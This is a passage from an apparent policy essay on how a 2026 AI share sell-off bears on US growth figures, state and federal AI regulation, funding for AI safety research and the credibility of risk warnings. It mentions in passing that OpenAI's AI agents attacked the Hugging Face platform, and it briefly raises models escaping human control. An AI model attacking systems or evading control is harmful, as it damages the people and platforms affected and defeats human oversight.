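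AI spending can be a small part of the economy and still supply nearly all its growth, because growth measures only the change from one period to the next. If the rest of the economy stays flat, all the growth comes from AI. AI spending therefore has to keep rising to add to growth. If companies spent the same amount in 2027 as in 2026, that spending would add nothing to growth in 2027.

Furman wrote that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other industries would have grown more. He guessed that this could have replaced about half of what the boom added to the economy.

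His 92% also included spending on imported equipment, which does not add to US production. Statisticians subtract imports from total spending when they calculate GDP. Suppose a company builds a $100 billion data centre in the United States with $60 billion of imported equipment. Investment rises by $100 billion and imports by $60 billion, so the project directly adds $40 billion to GDP. If the company cancels the project, the United States loses that $40 billion, about 0.12% of a year's GDP, and foreign manufacturers lose the other $60 billion.

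*The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by Federal Reserve economists (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), makes this correction for the whole country. It adds up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers to GDP growth, then subtracts net imports of computers and parts, scaling down the trade figures to allow for goods that households buy. Each category's contribution is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate, so one that makes up 2% of GDP and grows by 25% adds half a percentage point.

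According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), AI-related spending added about 0.75 points to GDP growth in the last quarter of 2025 before the correction for imports and 0.14 points after it. In the first quarter of 2026, it added 0.73 points after the correction, about a third of that quarter's 2.1% growth. These estimates are rough because the categories include software and power lines unrelated to AI and leave out the networking equipment inside data centres.

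In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, an analysis for the bank ING, Knightley (2026) reached a similar result for the year to the second quarter of 2026. Technology investment accounted for 50% of growth on the broadest measure and 36% on a narrower one that subtracted imports. Knightley settled on about a third.

The third quarter of 2026 was different. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, according to the official release, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Companies bought far more computers and software, but the economist Menzie Chinn's Econbrowser post *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as that investment added. Russian analysts quoted by the newspaper Kommersant estimated that AI-related imports took about 1.5 percentage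 points off growth. Chinn's calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which employs mostly American workers, so AI's full contribution was probably a little above zero.

| Period | Source | Before subtracting imports | After subtracting imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | Furman | 92% of growth | Not estimated |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Soto and colleagues | 0.75 points | 0.14 points |
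| First quarter of 2026 | Soto and colleagues | About 1.2 points | 0.73 points |
| Year to second quarter of 2026 | Knightley | 44–50% of growth | 36% of growth |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Econbrowser | About equal to imports | Close to zero |

AI's share of growth can look misleadingly large when growth is weak. *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) includes a chart showing growth of only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025. AI's 0.14 points would be about 70% of that, although it was one of the smallest contributions in the table. Furman's percentage has the same weakness, because the rest of the economy hardly grew in the period he measured. An economist quoted in Fortune (2026) credited AI-related sectors with only 0.3 points of the 2.5% average growth in the first three quarters of 2025.

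Politicians may still respond to the larger numbers. In May 2026 David Sacks, who had stepped down as President Trump's AI adviser in March, claimed that AI had supplied 75% of growth in the first quarter, according to Fortune (2026). The share was 56% before subtracting imports and 35% after, based on the Federal Reserve economists' figures. Sacks added that stopping progress in AI "would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". An official who believes that will resist rules on AI even if the true figure is much lower.

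### Share prices and household spending

AI also affects growth through share prices. People whose investments rise in value feel richer and spend more, even if they do not sell anything. Economists call this the wealth effect, and it works in reverse when prices fall.

Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, uses a standard estimate that household spending falls by 2 cents for each dollar of stock-market wealth lost. A $10 trillion loss would therefore cut spending by about $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP. He thinks that would slow growth substantially but probably not push a healthy economy into recession.

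Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the IMF, warned that a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust could cost American households more than $20 trillion, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. If households cut spending by 2 cents for each dollar of wealth they lost, they would spend $400 billion less. If AI companies cut US capital spending by $200 billion, 60% of which would have gone to imports, the direct loss to GDP would be $80 billion. Falling share prices could therefore hurt growth several times as much as the cut in capital spending.

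How much households would cut their spending depends on who loses the money. Knightley cites Federal Reserve research that found the richest fifth of households spend less than 1 cent of each extra dollar of wealth, while the rest spend about 7.5 cents. The richest fifth own most of the shares, so he assumes an average of 1.5 cents. On that basis, wealth gained since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 was adding about $144 billion a year to spending by mid-2026. This probably overstates AI's effect, because he counts the entire $33 trillion rise in households' financial assets, including gains unrelated to AI.

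Growth can slow even if share prices only stop rising. *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP*, published on Chinn's blog Econbrowser in August 2026, estimated that growth would be about two thirds of a percentage point lower if household wealth were flat over 2026. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 between June and December would be enough to keep wealth flat. By 4 December the index was 6.7% below its October record. Any fall since June was smaller than that, because the index was lower in June than at its October record.

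A crash could have a larger effect on politics than on the economy. About 62% of Americans told Gallup in 2025 that they owned stocks, often through retirement accounts, and more than half of people earning $30,000 to $80,000 have investment accounts. Many of them own too little for a crash to change their spending much, but they would see their savings shrink and might blame the government.

An AI crash would give politicians a reason to support the financial system, but they could do that without exempting AI developers from safety rules. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies bubbles, expects the Federal Reserve to respond to a crash by injecting huge amounts of cash, as it did after 2008. Lenders and shareholders would benefit most, and Congress could still require developers to test their models.

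### The dispute over a backstop

The most direct protection would be public money. On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government might "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", The Edge Singapore reported. Such a promise would have made borrowing cheaper for OpenAI by shifting risk to taxpayers. Friar also implied that discussions had begun, according to Storyboard18.

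Her remarks caused an uproar, and she withdrew them on LinkedIn within hours. She wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word "backstop" had muddied her point. The next day Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025).

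Sacks, who was still at the White House, also ruled out a federal bailout. He wrote that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models, and if one failed, others would take its place. Dataconomy (2025) reports that he wanted the government to help by making permits and power generation easier to obtain. Unnamed officials told Bloomberg that a bailout was not being considered (*Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

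Senator Elizabeth Warren was not reassured, and in a letter to the White House later that month she suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that officials would have "no choice but to step in". This is the dependence argument applied to one company. Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, arguing that technology companies fail all the time and that, unlike banks, none of them is too big to fail.

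Albergotti's point is persuasive if one developer fails while the others prosper. Customers could switch to another model, and a competitor could rent the idle chips. But in a bust, several developers might run short of money at once, and their lenders, landlords and suppliers would suffer too. Sacks's reason for refusing a bailout would not apply then, because there might be no healthy competitor to take over.

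The episode shows that a bailout was unpopular in 2025 and that the administration could refuse one with little political damage. It is weak evidence of what officials would do in an emergency, because nobody was about to default. In 2008, share prices plunged the day Congress rejected a bank rescue, and Congress passed an amended version four days later.

### What officials did, and the reasons they gave

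Less than three weeks after ruling out a bailout, Sacks warned that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession. He cited a Wall Street Journal report that AI investment had supplied nearly half of US growth in the first half of 2025, and said, "We can't afford to go backwards." When readers took this as support for a bailout, he said he still opposed one and did not think it necessary, according to Asianet Newsable. An adviser to the president was giving the economy as a reason to keep AI investment going, but he did not name a rule that the government had dropped for that reason, which would have been better evidence of influence.

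The campaign against state AI laws is closer to the protection this view predicts. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on such laws from a budget bill. Trump revived the proposed ban that November in a social media post. He argued that state rules threatened AI investment, which he called an engine of growth, and that China would catch up unless the United States had a single federal standard. In December he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

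Sacks put more weight on China. In January 2026 he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that if the states had 1,200 different AI laws, "I worry that we could lose the AI race", according to Fortune (2026). If competition with China is the main motive, a bust would not remove it, and officials might worry even more if US developers were short of money.

Officials have used competition with China to justify opposite policies. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip in China. *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump* (Mukherjee, 2025) reports that Huang then lobbied Trump and his advisers, arguing that the restrictions would push other countries towards Chinese suppliers, and that the government reversed its decision within days of an Oval Office meeting in July. Officials linked the reversal to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. They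 also hoped to keep China reliant on American chips, according to *Trump briefly considered breaking up Nvidia to spur competition, then backed off* (Sims).

Nvidia clearly influenced that decision, but the case does not show that Trump feared for the economy. He said he had considered breaking up the company until aides told him how hard it would be for competitors to catch up. A persuasive chief executive with access to the president may be able to change policy whether or not the country depends on his industry.

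The industry also received favourable treatment on tariffs. AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025, and the administration largely exempted the equipment that data centres need from its broadest tariffs, according to Axios. This saved the industry a lot of money and probably kept construction going. But the protection was incomplete, as a 15% tariff on polysilicon products, including solar equipment that helps power data centres, was due to start on 4 December 2026, in the middle of the sell-off, according to Kommersant.

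On 29 September 2026, a week before the Nasdaq's record, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Trump described it as a way for the companies to police themselves, a reason that has nothing to do with growth or China. A government that disliked regulation would also have preferred a voluntary accord, so this one is weak evidence that economic dependence on the industry shaped the government's choice.

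Three days earlier, Trump had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press. The phrase does not show whether he was thinking of growth or of China. His government had announced a dialogue with China about advanced AI the day before, so he evidently thought the United States could discuss the dangers with a rival without slowing down.

Trump's intervention for Huang was the only one of these acts to take place during the sell-off. Nvidia's board had refused to take Huang back after he admitted an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China, but it reversed its decision on 23 November. Trump called his intervention "very important" and said his administration had told Nvidia it had no national security concerns about Huang's return, according to Times Leader's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Vice President JD Vance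 also lobbied the board.

Asked about the security risk, Trump said that losing someone with Huang's mind would be a greater threat, according to Mediafax's *Trump a câștigat până la 15 milioane de dolari din acțiunile Nvidia*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times story. He therefore defended his intervention on grounds of talent and national strength, not growth. He may also have had a personal interest. His financial disclosures indicate that he could have owned up to 370,000 Nvidia shares at the end of September. The share price rose by about $40 on the day Huang returned, which would have meant a gain of up to $15 million.

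Kathleen Day, who studies financial crises at Johns Hopkins University, thought Huang's reinstatement was meant to give the stock market a short-term boost. She could be right, since Nvidia's jump helped end a seven-day losing streak for the S&P 500. But reinstating a chief executive does not exempt anyone from a safety rule. The scandal also gave Congress more reason to investigate Nvidia. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said the rush to reinstate Huang showed "the need for Congress to act".

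Other parts of the government did not try to prop up share prices. According to The Brussels Times, investors at the start of December expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that month because inflation was too high. They expected this even after official figures showed that the US had lost 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had predicted a gain of more than 80,000.

### States that regulated during the boom

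California has regulated AI even though it depends on the industry more than most places do. Many of the leading developers have their headquarters there, and the state relies heavily on income tax from high earners, including tax on their gains from shares. In September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the state's law on safety frameworks and incident reports. New York, which depends on Wall Street's profits, followed in December with the RAISE Act.

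Both governors did weaken what legislators had proposed. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that could have made developers liable for catastrophic harm. He noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, though his main objection was that the bill judged models by their size and cost instead of how people used them. The New York legislature had approved fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the maximum down to $3 million.

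Governments' dependence on AI spending may affect how strict a law is more than whether it passes. A reporting requirement costs a developer very little compared with its spending on chips. If safety tests for a new model cost $100 million and the data centre that trained it cost $100 billion, the tests would add 0.1% to the cost, which would barely affect investors or GDP. A limit on computing power, by contrast, would directly reduce the spending that governments want to keep.

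In November 2026 voters approved local limits on data centres, which do not fit this pattern because they restrict construction itself. Voters backed them even though, as Martin observed that week, the AI sector was holding up an alarming amount of the US economy. The drawbacks of a data centre fall mostly on the people nearby, while its contribution to growth and share prices is spread across the country. A town council therefore has much less reason than a president to protect the industry.

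Members of Congress from both parties also proposed stricter safety bills while AI shares were falling. So far, the sell-off has not made politicians as a whole more protective of the industry. But it had caused little visible hardship by 4 December, and a recession would be a harder test.

### Whether dependence makes governments want safer developers

A government that depends on an industry also has a reason to prevent it from causing disasters. If an AI system shut down a power grid, customers might stop using similar products, courts might order developers to suspend them, and investors might sell their shares. An official who cared only about growth could therefore support safety rules.

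Air travel is a useful comparison. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress offered US airlines up to $15 billion in grants and loan guarantees within two weeks. Two months later it created a federal agency to take over the screening of passengers. Lawmakers could protect the airlines by making them safer, because people would not fly until they felt safe.

The comparison holds best for harms that customers can see and blame on a particular company. After a hijacking, everyone understands why passengers stay at home. A model that might escape human control in a few years doesn't put customers off today, so a government thinking about next year's growth has little reason to pay to prevent the escape. The government might even conceal a near miss to avoid frightening investors.

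Dependence also makes some safety measures harder to use. Suppose evaluators discover that a model can help people make biological weapons. The government can order the developer to withdraw it at once if few businesses rely on it. But if hospitals, banks and government offices use it, withdrawing it would cause immediate harm, and officials might wait for a fix. They would have wanted better testing before release, but they would find it harder to act on a bad result afterward.

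If AI spending collapsed and stayed low, the industry would contribute less to growth, and governments would have less to lose by regulating it. In the first months, though, governments would be trying to revive investment, and would probably accept audits and incident reports more readily than anything that delayed a training run. Congress could avoid much of that conflict by passing rules during the slump that take effect only once the economy recovers, so that they don't add to developers' costs before then.

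## The view that safety work would lose its funding

A bust could cut funding for AI safety work, perhaps by more than it slowed AI. Grants, company budgets and taxes pay for the researchers and evaluators who do this work, and many of the grants come from people who made their fortunes in technology shares. If the cuts left nobody who could test a model, safety rules would be of little use.

### Who pays for safety work

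Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety research, security and bringing new people into the field. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million. Commitments can cover several years, so charities may not have received all of this money yet.

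*2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, which include global health and farm animal welfare. It was on track for $2 billion in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). One grant of $36 million went to Redwood Research, which OpenAI later brought in to analyse how its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that this kind of safety infrastructure would clearly not exist without philanthropy.

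Other organisations advise rich donors or make small grants. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* names Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project among the advisers. One fund in the *AI safety funder bulletin* gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, but warns of delays while it reorganises. People who live on grants of that size rarely have savings to cover a bad year.

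The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, could become a much larger funder of safety work. Its 26% stake in the company was worth about $130 billion in late 2025, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. The foundation lists "AI resilience" among its main areas, but it is unclear how much of its money will go to preventing severe harm.

AI companies employ their own safety researchers but do not usually publish what this costs. Anthropic also gives to outside policy work. It put its total support for Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, at $40 million (Anthropic, 2026).

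Governments pay for safety institutes out of taxes. Britain set aside £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and in 2024 Congress gave the American institute up to $10 million. These budgets do not fall automatically when share prices do, but they are small compared with what Coefficient Giving now commits.

### Donors whose wealth moves with AI shares

In his 2024 post on a possible crash, Benjamin Todd pointed out that many AI safety donors hold shares in AI companies. He named Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, which he believed still owned shares in Meta, and donors with stakes in Anthropic. He also expected other investments to fall at the same time, so donors' capital might halve.

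A simple portfolio shows how that could happen. Suppose a funder has $10 billion, with 60% in AI shares that fall by 70% and 40% in other assets that fall by 20%. The share of its money that remains is

0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50

or $5 billion. If the funder had been giving away $500 million a year, it was spending 5% of its assets. To keep its grants unchanged it would now have to spend 10%.

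By 4 December, the 2026 sell-off had caused much smaller losses than this. If the funder's AI shares had fallen as far as the Nasdaq Composite and its other assets as far as the S&P 500, it would have lost about 10% of its total assets.

In late 2025 Moskovitz had a personal fortune of about $11 billion, and Good Ventures held roughly another $10 billion, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. It is unclear how much of that $21 billion is in AI shares. Coefficient Giving expected to give $2 billion in 2026, which is nearly 10% of the total. If the total halved, $2 billion would be 19% of it, and giving that much every year would use up the money in a little over five years unless the investments recovered or other donors gave more. Some other donors already contribute, but Coefficient Giving would probably have to cut its grants.

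Halving the funding would still leave about $500 million a year for AI safety, well above the 2025 level. But a charity that had doubled its staff because of the 2026 grants would have to lay people off. Todd worried that cancelled projects would hurt morale, leading to quarrels in the community and bad press, which would lower morale further.

The field may also be shorter of grantmakers than of money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving's AI team, claims that dozens of philanthropists want to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but that a shortage of people who can find and vet projects is holding this up. It says a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. If the post is right, a bust would first reduce the money waiting to be granted, and grants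 might fall by much less than donors' wealth. Coefficient Giving has a reason to stress the shortage when it is recruiting, but the jump in commitments in August suggests that the money was available.

### The collapse of FTX

Safety organisations have lost a major funder before. In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto exchange, FTX, launched the Future Fund, which planned to give at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes.

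FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. The staff of the FTX Future Fund had resigned the day before, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promises. The collapse ended a contest that offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for essays that changed the fund's views on AI. Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023, but with only $225,000 in prizes.

Some charities also had to give back money they had already received. Effective Ventures, the group that included the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to return about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, said it would return $1.25 million.

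It is unclear exactly when funding recovered. In 2024, Todd still used 2023 as his example of a severe shortage. But Open Philanthropy alone committed slightly more to AI safety in 2024 than the Future Fund had promised to all its causes, which suggests the field as a whole recovered in roughly two years. Some projects never recovered. Meta's shares lost almost two thirds of their value in 2022 but nearly tripled in 2023, which probably helped Moskovitz and Tuna give more. An AI bust without such a rebound could reduce funding for longer.

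Todd expected an AI crash to cause a milder shortage than the one in 2023. AI companies have real products and revenue, so their shares would probably keep some value. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics at the non-profit SecureBio, told Transformer that even if the whole industry collapsed, nobody would claw back donations funded by shares that employees had earned honestly. A charity could therefore keep what it had received but might not get the rest of what a donor had promised.

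An AI bust could be worse than FTX's bankruptcy in one respect, because it could reduce many donors' wealth at once. FTX's bankruptcy destroyed one fund, and charities could turn to donors whose wealth came from elsewhere. By 2026 many of the new donors worked at AI companies, so a charity that had recruited five donors to avoid relying on one might find that all five held shares in Anthropic.

### How much depends on Anthropic

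Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. In January 2026, Dario Amodei presented the pledge as a response to dangerous concentrations of wealth, according to Fore (2026), *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*. The pledge was worth $112 billion at the $83 offer price of November 2026, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story on KSL.

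The founders together own about 1.69 billion shares, so each $1 change in the share price changes the value of the pledge by about $1.35 billion. At the shares' low point on 25 November, the pledge was worth about $100 billion, $12 billion less than at the offer price. That drop was about twelve times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety for the whole year.

Even so, the pledge had grown greatly in value during 2026. Transformer estimated it at $37.8 billion in February, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. If the shares fell 70% from the offer price, the pledge would be worth about $34 billion, slightly less than in February. A severe bust would therefore destroy most of a windfall that charities have not yet received, but would do less harm to their existing work.

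Anthropic and its staff may also give a great deal. The company matches employees' gifts of shares and plans to put 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund. The New Indian Express reports that these plans and the founders' pledge together cover roughly a fifth of Anthropic's shares, worth about $300 billion at the offer price.

Safety work will get only part of this money. Donors may prefer global health or animal welfare, and Anthropic has said its fund could pay people whose jobs AI affects. Donors also don't have to give. Anthropic calls the founders' pledges voluntary and revocable in its prospectus, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*.

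The donors also can't sell quickly to protect their gifts from a crash. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the day of the listing and may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most will have to set the date, price and number of shares in advance, and many will wait 60 days before a sale. The founders face longer limits, according to the prospectus terms reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. They may transfer up to 29% of their shares from mid-May 2027 at the latest, and generally have to keep the rest until about November 2027. If AI shares halved in early 2027, the founders would still hold nearly all their shares. Some employees are better protected, because Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026.

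There is little evidence of how funders reacted to the sell-off, and it is unclear whether any large safety funder changed its grant plans between October and December. The charities that spoke to the Associated Press after Anthropic's listing were still preparing to grow, but did not count on an immediate windfall. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, had spent months removing obstacles to expansion. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with each dollar, has long supported AI safety. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animal research, said effective altruists had learned not to depend too heavily on any single funder.

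### Mission hedging

Some donors hold AI shares as part of a strategy called mission hedging. They argue that if AI advances quickly, their shares will rise, giving them more money when the danger is greatest. If AI disappoints, they will have less money but also less need for it.

Suppose AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly. AI shares gain 70% if it advances quickly and lose 70% if it advances slowly, while other assets keep their value. Both investments leave a donor with the same amount of money on average, but the good it does depends on whether a dollar is more useful if AI advances quickly or slowly. In the table, a dollar does either two units of good in one case and one in the other, or 1.5 units in both.

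| A dollar does more good if | Average good per dollar in AI shares | Average good per dollar in other assets |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances quickly | 1.85 | 1.50 |
| Speed makes no difference | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| AI advances slowly | 1.15 | 1.50 |

The 1.85 comes from 0.5 × 1.7 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 1. A donor who expects safety work to matter most during fast progress should therefore prefer AI shares. One of Todd's readers argued the opposite, that a donor who thinks people can make AI safe only if it arrives slowly should want more money in the slow case, and so should choose investments that do well when AI shares crash.

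Mission hedging also depends on share prices following AI progress. Todd conceded that safety groups could lose funding without much change in when advanced AI arrives. The 2026 sell-off was closer to that than to a fall caused by slower progress, because debt seems to have driven much of it while models kept improving. A donor with AI shares would have had less money to give, with no less reason to worry about AI risk.

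The strongest objection in the forum discussion of Todd's post concerned conflicts of interest. One commenter compared safety donors who own AI shares with climate donors who invest in oil. The safety donors might not support a pause in AI development because it would make them poorer. Another commenter suggested holding the shares in a foundation or a donor-advised fund, an account whose money can only go to charity, so that nobody would gain personally. The first commenter replied that a person who hopes to give away a billion dollars still has a reason to want the shares to rise.

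Todd shared the concern but thought selling would mean giving up too much potential gain. He wrote that if AI transformed the economy, AI companies might grow from 5% of the stock market to more than half, and a donor who held the whole market would miss at least 90% of the gains from holding only AI shares. About half of his own shares were in AI companies, so he had a financial interest in the question.

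Some funders and charities have tried to limit this conflict of interest. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025, into a non-profit vehicle. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI does accept money from large developers.

Employees' donations are harder to police. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest revision of Anthropic's safety policy, noted that the company's staff could become a major source of money for the same non-profits that might review its safety claims. Transformer wrote that groups like PauseAI, which wants to halt frontier development, were unlikely to get much of it. Those groups would therefore lose little directly if Anthropic's shares collapsed. A bust would do more harm to organisations that work with developers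 to study and test models. Transformer has an interest in this question because Coefficient Giving is its publisher's main funder.

### Safety teams inside AI companies

Companies do not always protect this work when they cut jobs. Microsoft cut 10,000 jobs in early 2023, including its entire ethics and society team, which helped product designers follow the company's principles for responsible AI. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI and was investing billions in OpenAI at the time. The team worked more on the effects of ordinary products than on severe harm, so the case is only a rough guide to what a frontier developer would do.

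Safety research can lose resources even during a boom. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new "superalignment" team, which would work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders resigned, and one of them, Jan Leike, wrote that his researchers had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI was raising more money than ever at the time.

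Developers short of cash would probably keep the safety work that their customers and regulators demand, such as filters against misuse and the frameworks that California requires. Research on systems that do not exist yet would be easier to drop, because it brings in no money in the near term. It is unclear whether the 2026 sell-off led any frontier developer to add or remove safety staff.

### More researchers and cheaper chips

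A bust might also make safety work cheaper. In the discussion *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, a commenter expected many AI researchers to lose their jobs and thought many of them could move into safety, depending on their skills and the pay. Vladimir Nesov's point that a crash would make computing cheap also applies to safety researchers. Remmelt Ellen took this point to mean that prices could fall to little more than the cost of electricity and operations.

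Suppose a safety organisation spends $10 million a year. It pays 20 researchers $300,000 each, and spends $4 million on a million hours of chip time at $4 an hour. Its grants then fall by half. If chip time drops to $1 an hour, the organisation can buy the same million hours for $1 million and spend the remaining $4 million on 13 researchers. If salaries also fall by a quarter, it can afford nearly 18, so half the money would buy the same computing power and almost as many staff.

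Prices fall a long way in this example, and the saving depends on how much of the budget goes on chips. An organisation that writes policy proposals spends almost nothing on chips, so it would gain only from lower salaries. Chip prices also might not fall for everyone, since a shortage could outlast the fall in share prices, as it did in the autumn of 2026.

The researchers who lost their jobs would still need someone to hire them, just when philanthropists had less to spend. Government institutes could gain more. Berger told Smith that the institutes had found it hard to keep staff, and a bust would leave fewer companies able to outbid them. To benefit, they would need permission to hire quickly, before a recession cut tax revenue and squeezed their budgets.

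## The view that warnings about AI would be dismissed as hype

Safety researchers who kept their jobs through a bust would still need politicians to listen to them. Anton Leicht expected frontier research to survive a market correction, but he was much less confident that the reputation of people who warn about AI would survive it.

### Why lawmakers might stop listening

Leicht wrote in 2025 that most experts on frontier AI had earned policymakers' trust by correctly predicting faster progress than others expected. To keep making that case, they quoted the most impressive test results and largest investment figures, and avoided discussing signs of slower progress. If prices then collapsed, lawmakers would take this as proof that the experts had been wrong. Policymakers were already asking him what it meant for AI that GPT-5 was a flop.

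He expected four consequences. First, the experts would lose credibility, because officials keep notes of meetings and can compare old forecasts with new ones. Second, policies that favour the industry, such as easier permits and subsidies, would lose support, and environmentalists, copyright campaigners and unions would say they had been right to oppose them. Third, proposals to prevent catastrophes would suffer, because they usually assume that AI will become very powerful. They already lacked a natural political base, since the right disliked regulation and much of the left did not believe in rapid progress. Fourth, populists in both parties could use the crash to dismiss serious claims about AI while campaigning against the technology.

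The loss of trust could also make the crash worse. AI companies need governments to approve data centres and buy their products, so investors would become more nervous if politicians lost interest.

Leicht thought it was too late for experts to protect themselves by adding caveats. He read Sam Altman's remarks about overexcited investors as an attempt to do this, and thought policymakers saw through it. An expert who explained after a crash that the forecast had been about computing power, not share prices, might be correct but would only remind people of the forecast. He advised experts to "do nothing", "go into hiding a little bit" and return when interest revived.

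He did not think this outcome was certain, because investors might move their money from one kind of AI company to another. A small correction could even help if it led policymakers to stop judging AI by the latest product, since some of the worst risks come from systems that developers use internally.

Benjamin Todd similarly warned in his 2024 post that people who had loudly urged caution could be branded as alarmists and "look pretty dumb for a while", and that new policies would probably be harder to pass for some years. Although he didn't consider this reaction rational, he recommended saying publicly before a crash that one was possible, and not exaggerating what AI would soon be able to do.

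Todd's advice seems better for anyone who still has time to follow it. Leicht's advice has a serious drawback. If everyone who studies the dangers keeps quiet, only people who think there was never any danger will be left to explain the crash.

### What a fall in share prices can show

A share price reflects the profits investors expect, not what the technology can do. Suppose AI is worth $1 trillion a year to the businesses that use it, and developers keep 20% of that, or $200 billion, as profit. If competition cuts that to 10%, their profits halve and their share prices might too, although AI does the same work. Lower prices for AI would also let more people use capable models, so the risk of misuse could rise while share prices fell.

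Discussing the 2026 sell-off in *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, the economist Paul Krugman supposes for the sake of argument that AI will speed up growth and move income from workers to owners of capital. Even then, he writes, the valuations of the leading AI companies would make sense only if those companies captured the profits.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) wrote in *Game over, man* on 16 November that the bubble seemed to have popped. His main reasons were that developers of language models had no lasting technical advantage over one another, so they struggled to make money, and that Nvidia was unlikely to keep financing its customers. Neither reason implies that AI is harmless. If many companies can build equally capable models, investors will earn less, but governments will have more developers to supervise.

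Financial weakness could itself add to the danger. Gwynne Dyer, a columnist in the Cyprus Mail, argues that AI companies have borrowed so much that they are afraid to slow down, because doing so could set off a crash.

Share prices do carry some information about progress. Suppose a lawmaker thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that a crash has a 30% chance of happening if progress is fast and a 60% chance if it is slow. After a crash, the lawmaker should put the probability of fast progress at

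(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.15 / 0.45 ≈ 33%

That is below 50% but well above zero. If a crash were equally likely in both cases, for instance because high interest rates caused it, the estimate should not change.

A lower estimate of the risk might still justify a lot of safety work. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, even though he was unsure how much to worry. He points out that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. A market crash would not change that calculation, provided the risk is at least that large to begin with.

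Such calculations are weak because nobody can measure the probability. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* (2026) calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and the percentages guesswork. A lawmaker who trusted the percentages only because the forecasters seemed successful might well stop trusting them if AI shares fell.

### The argument that warnings sell AI

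Some critics never trusted the warnings, arguing that talk of catastrophe makes AI sound powerful and therefore worth buying. Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that draws on hype and adds to it.

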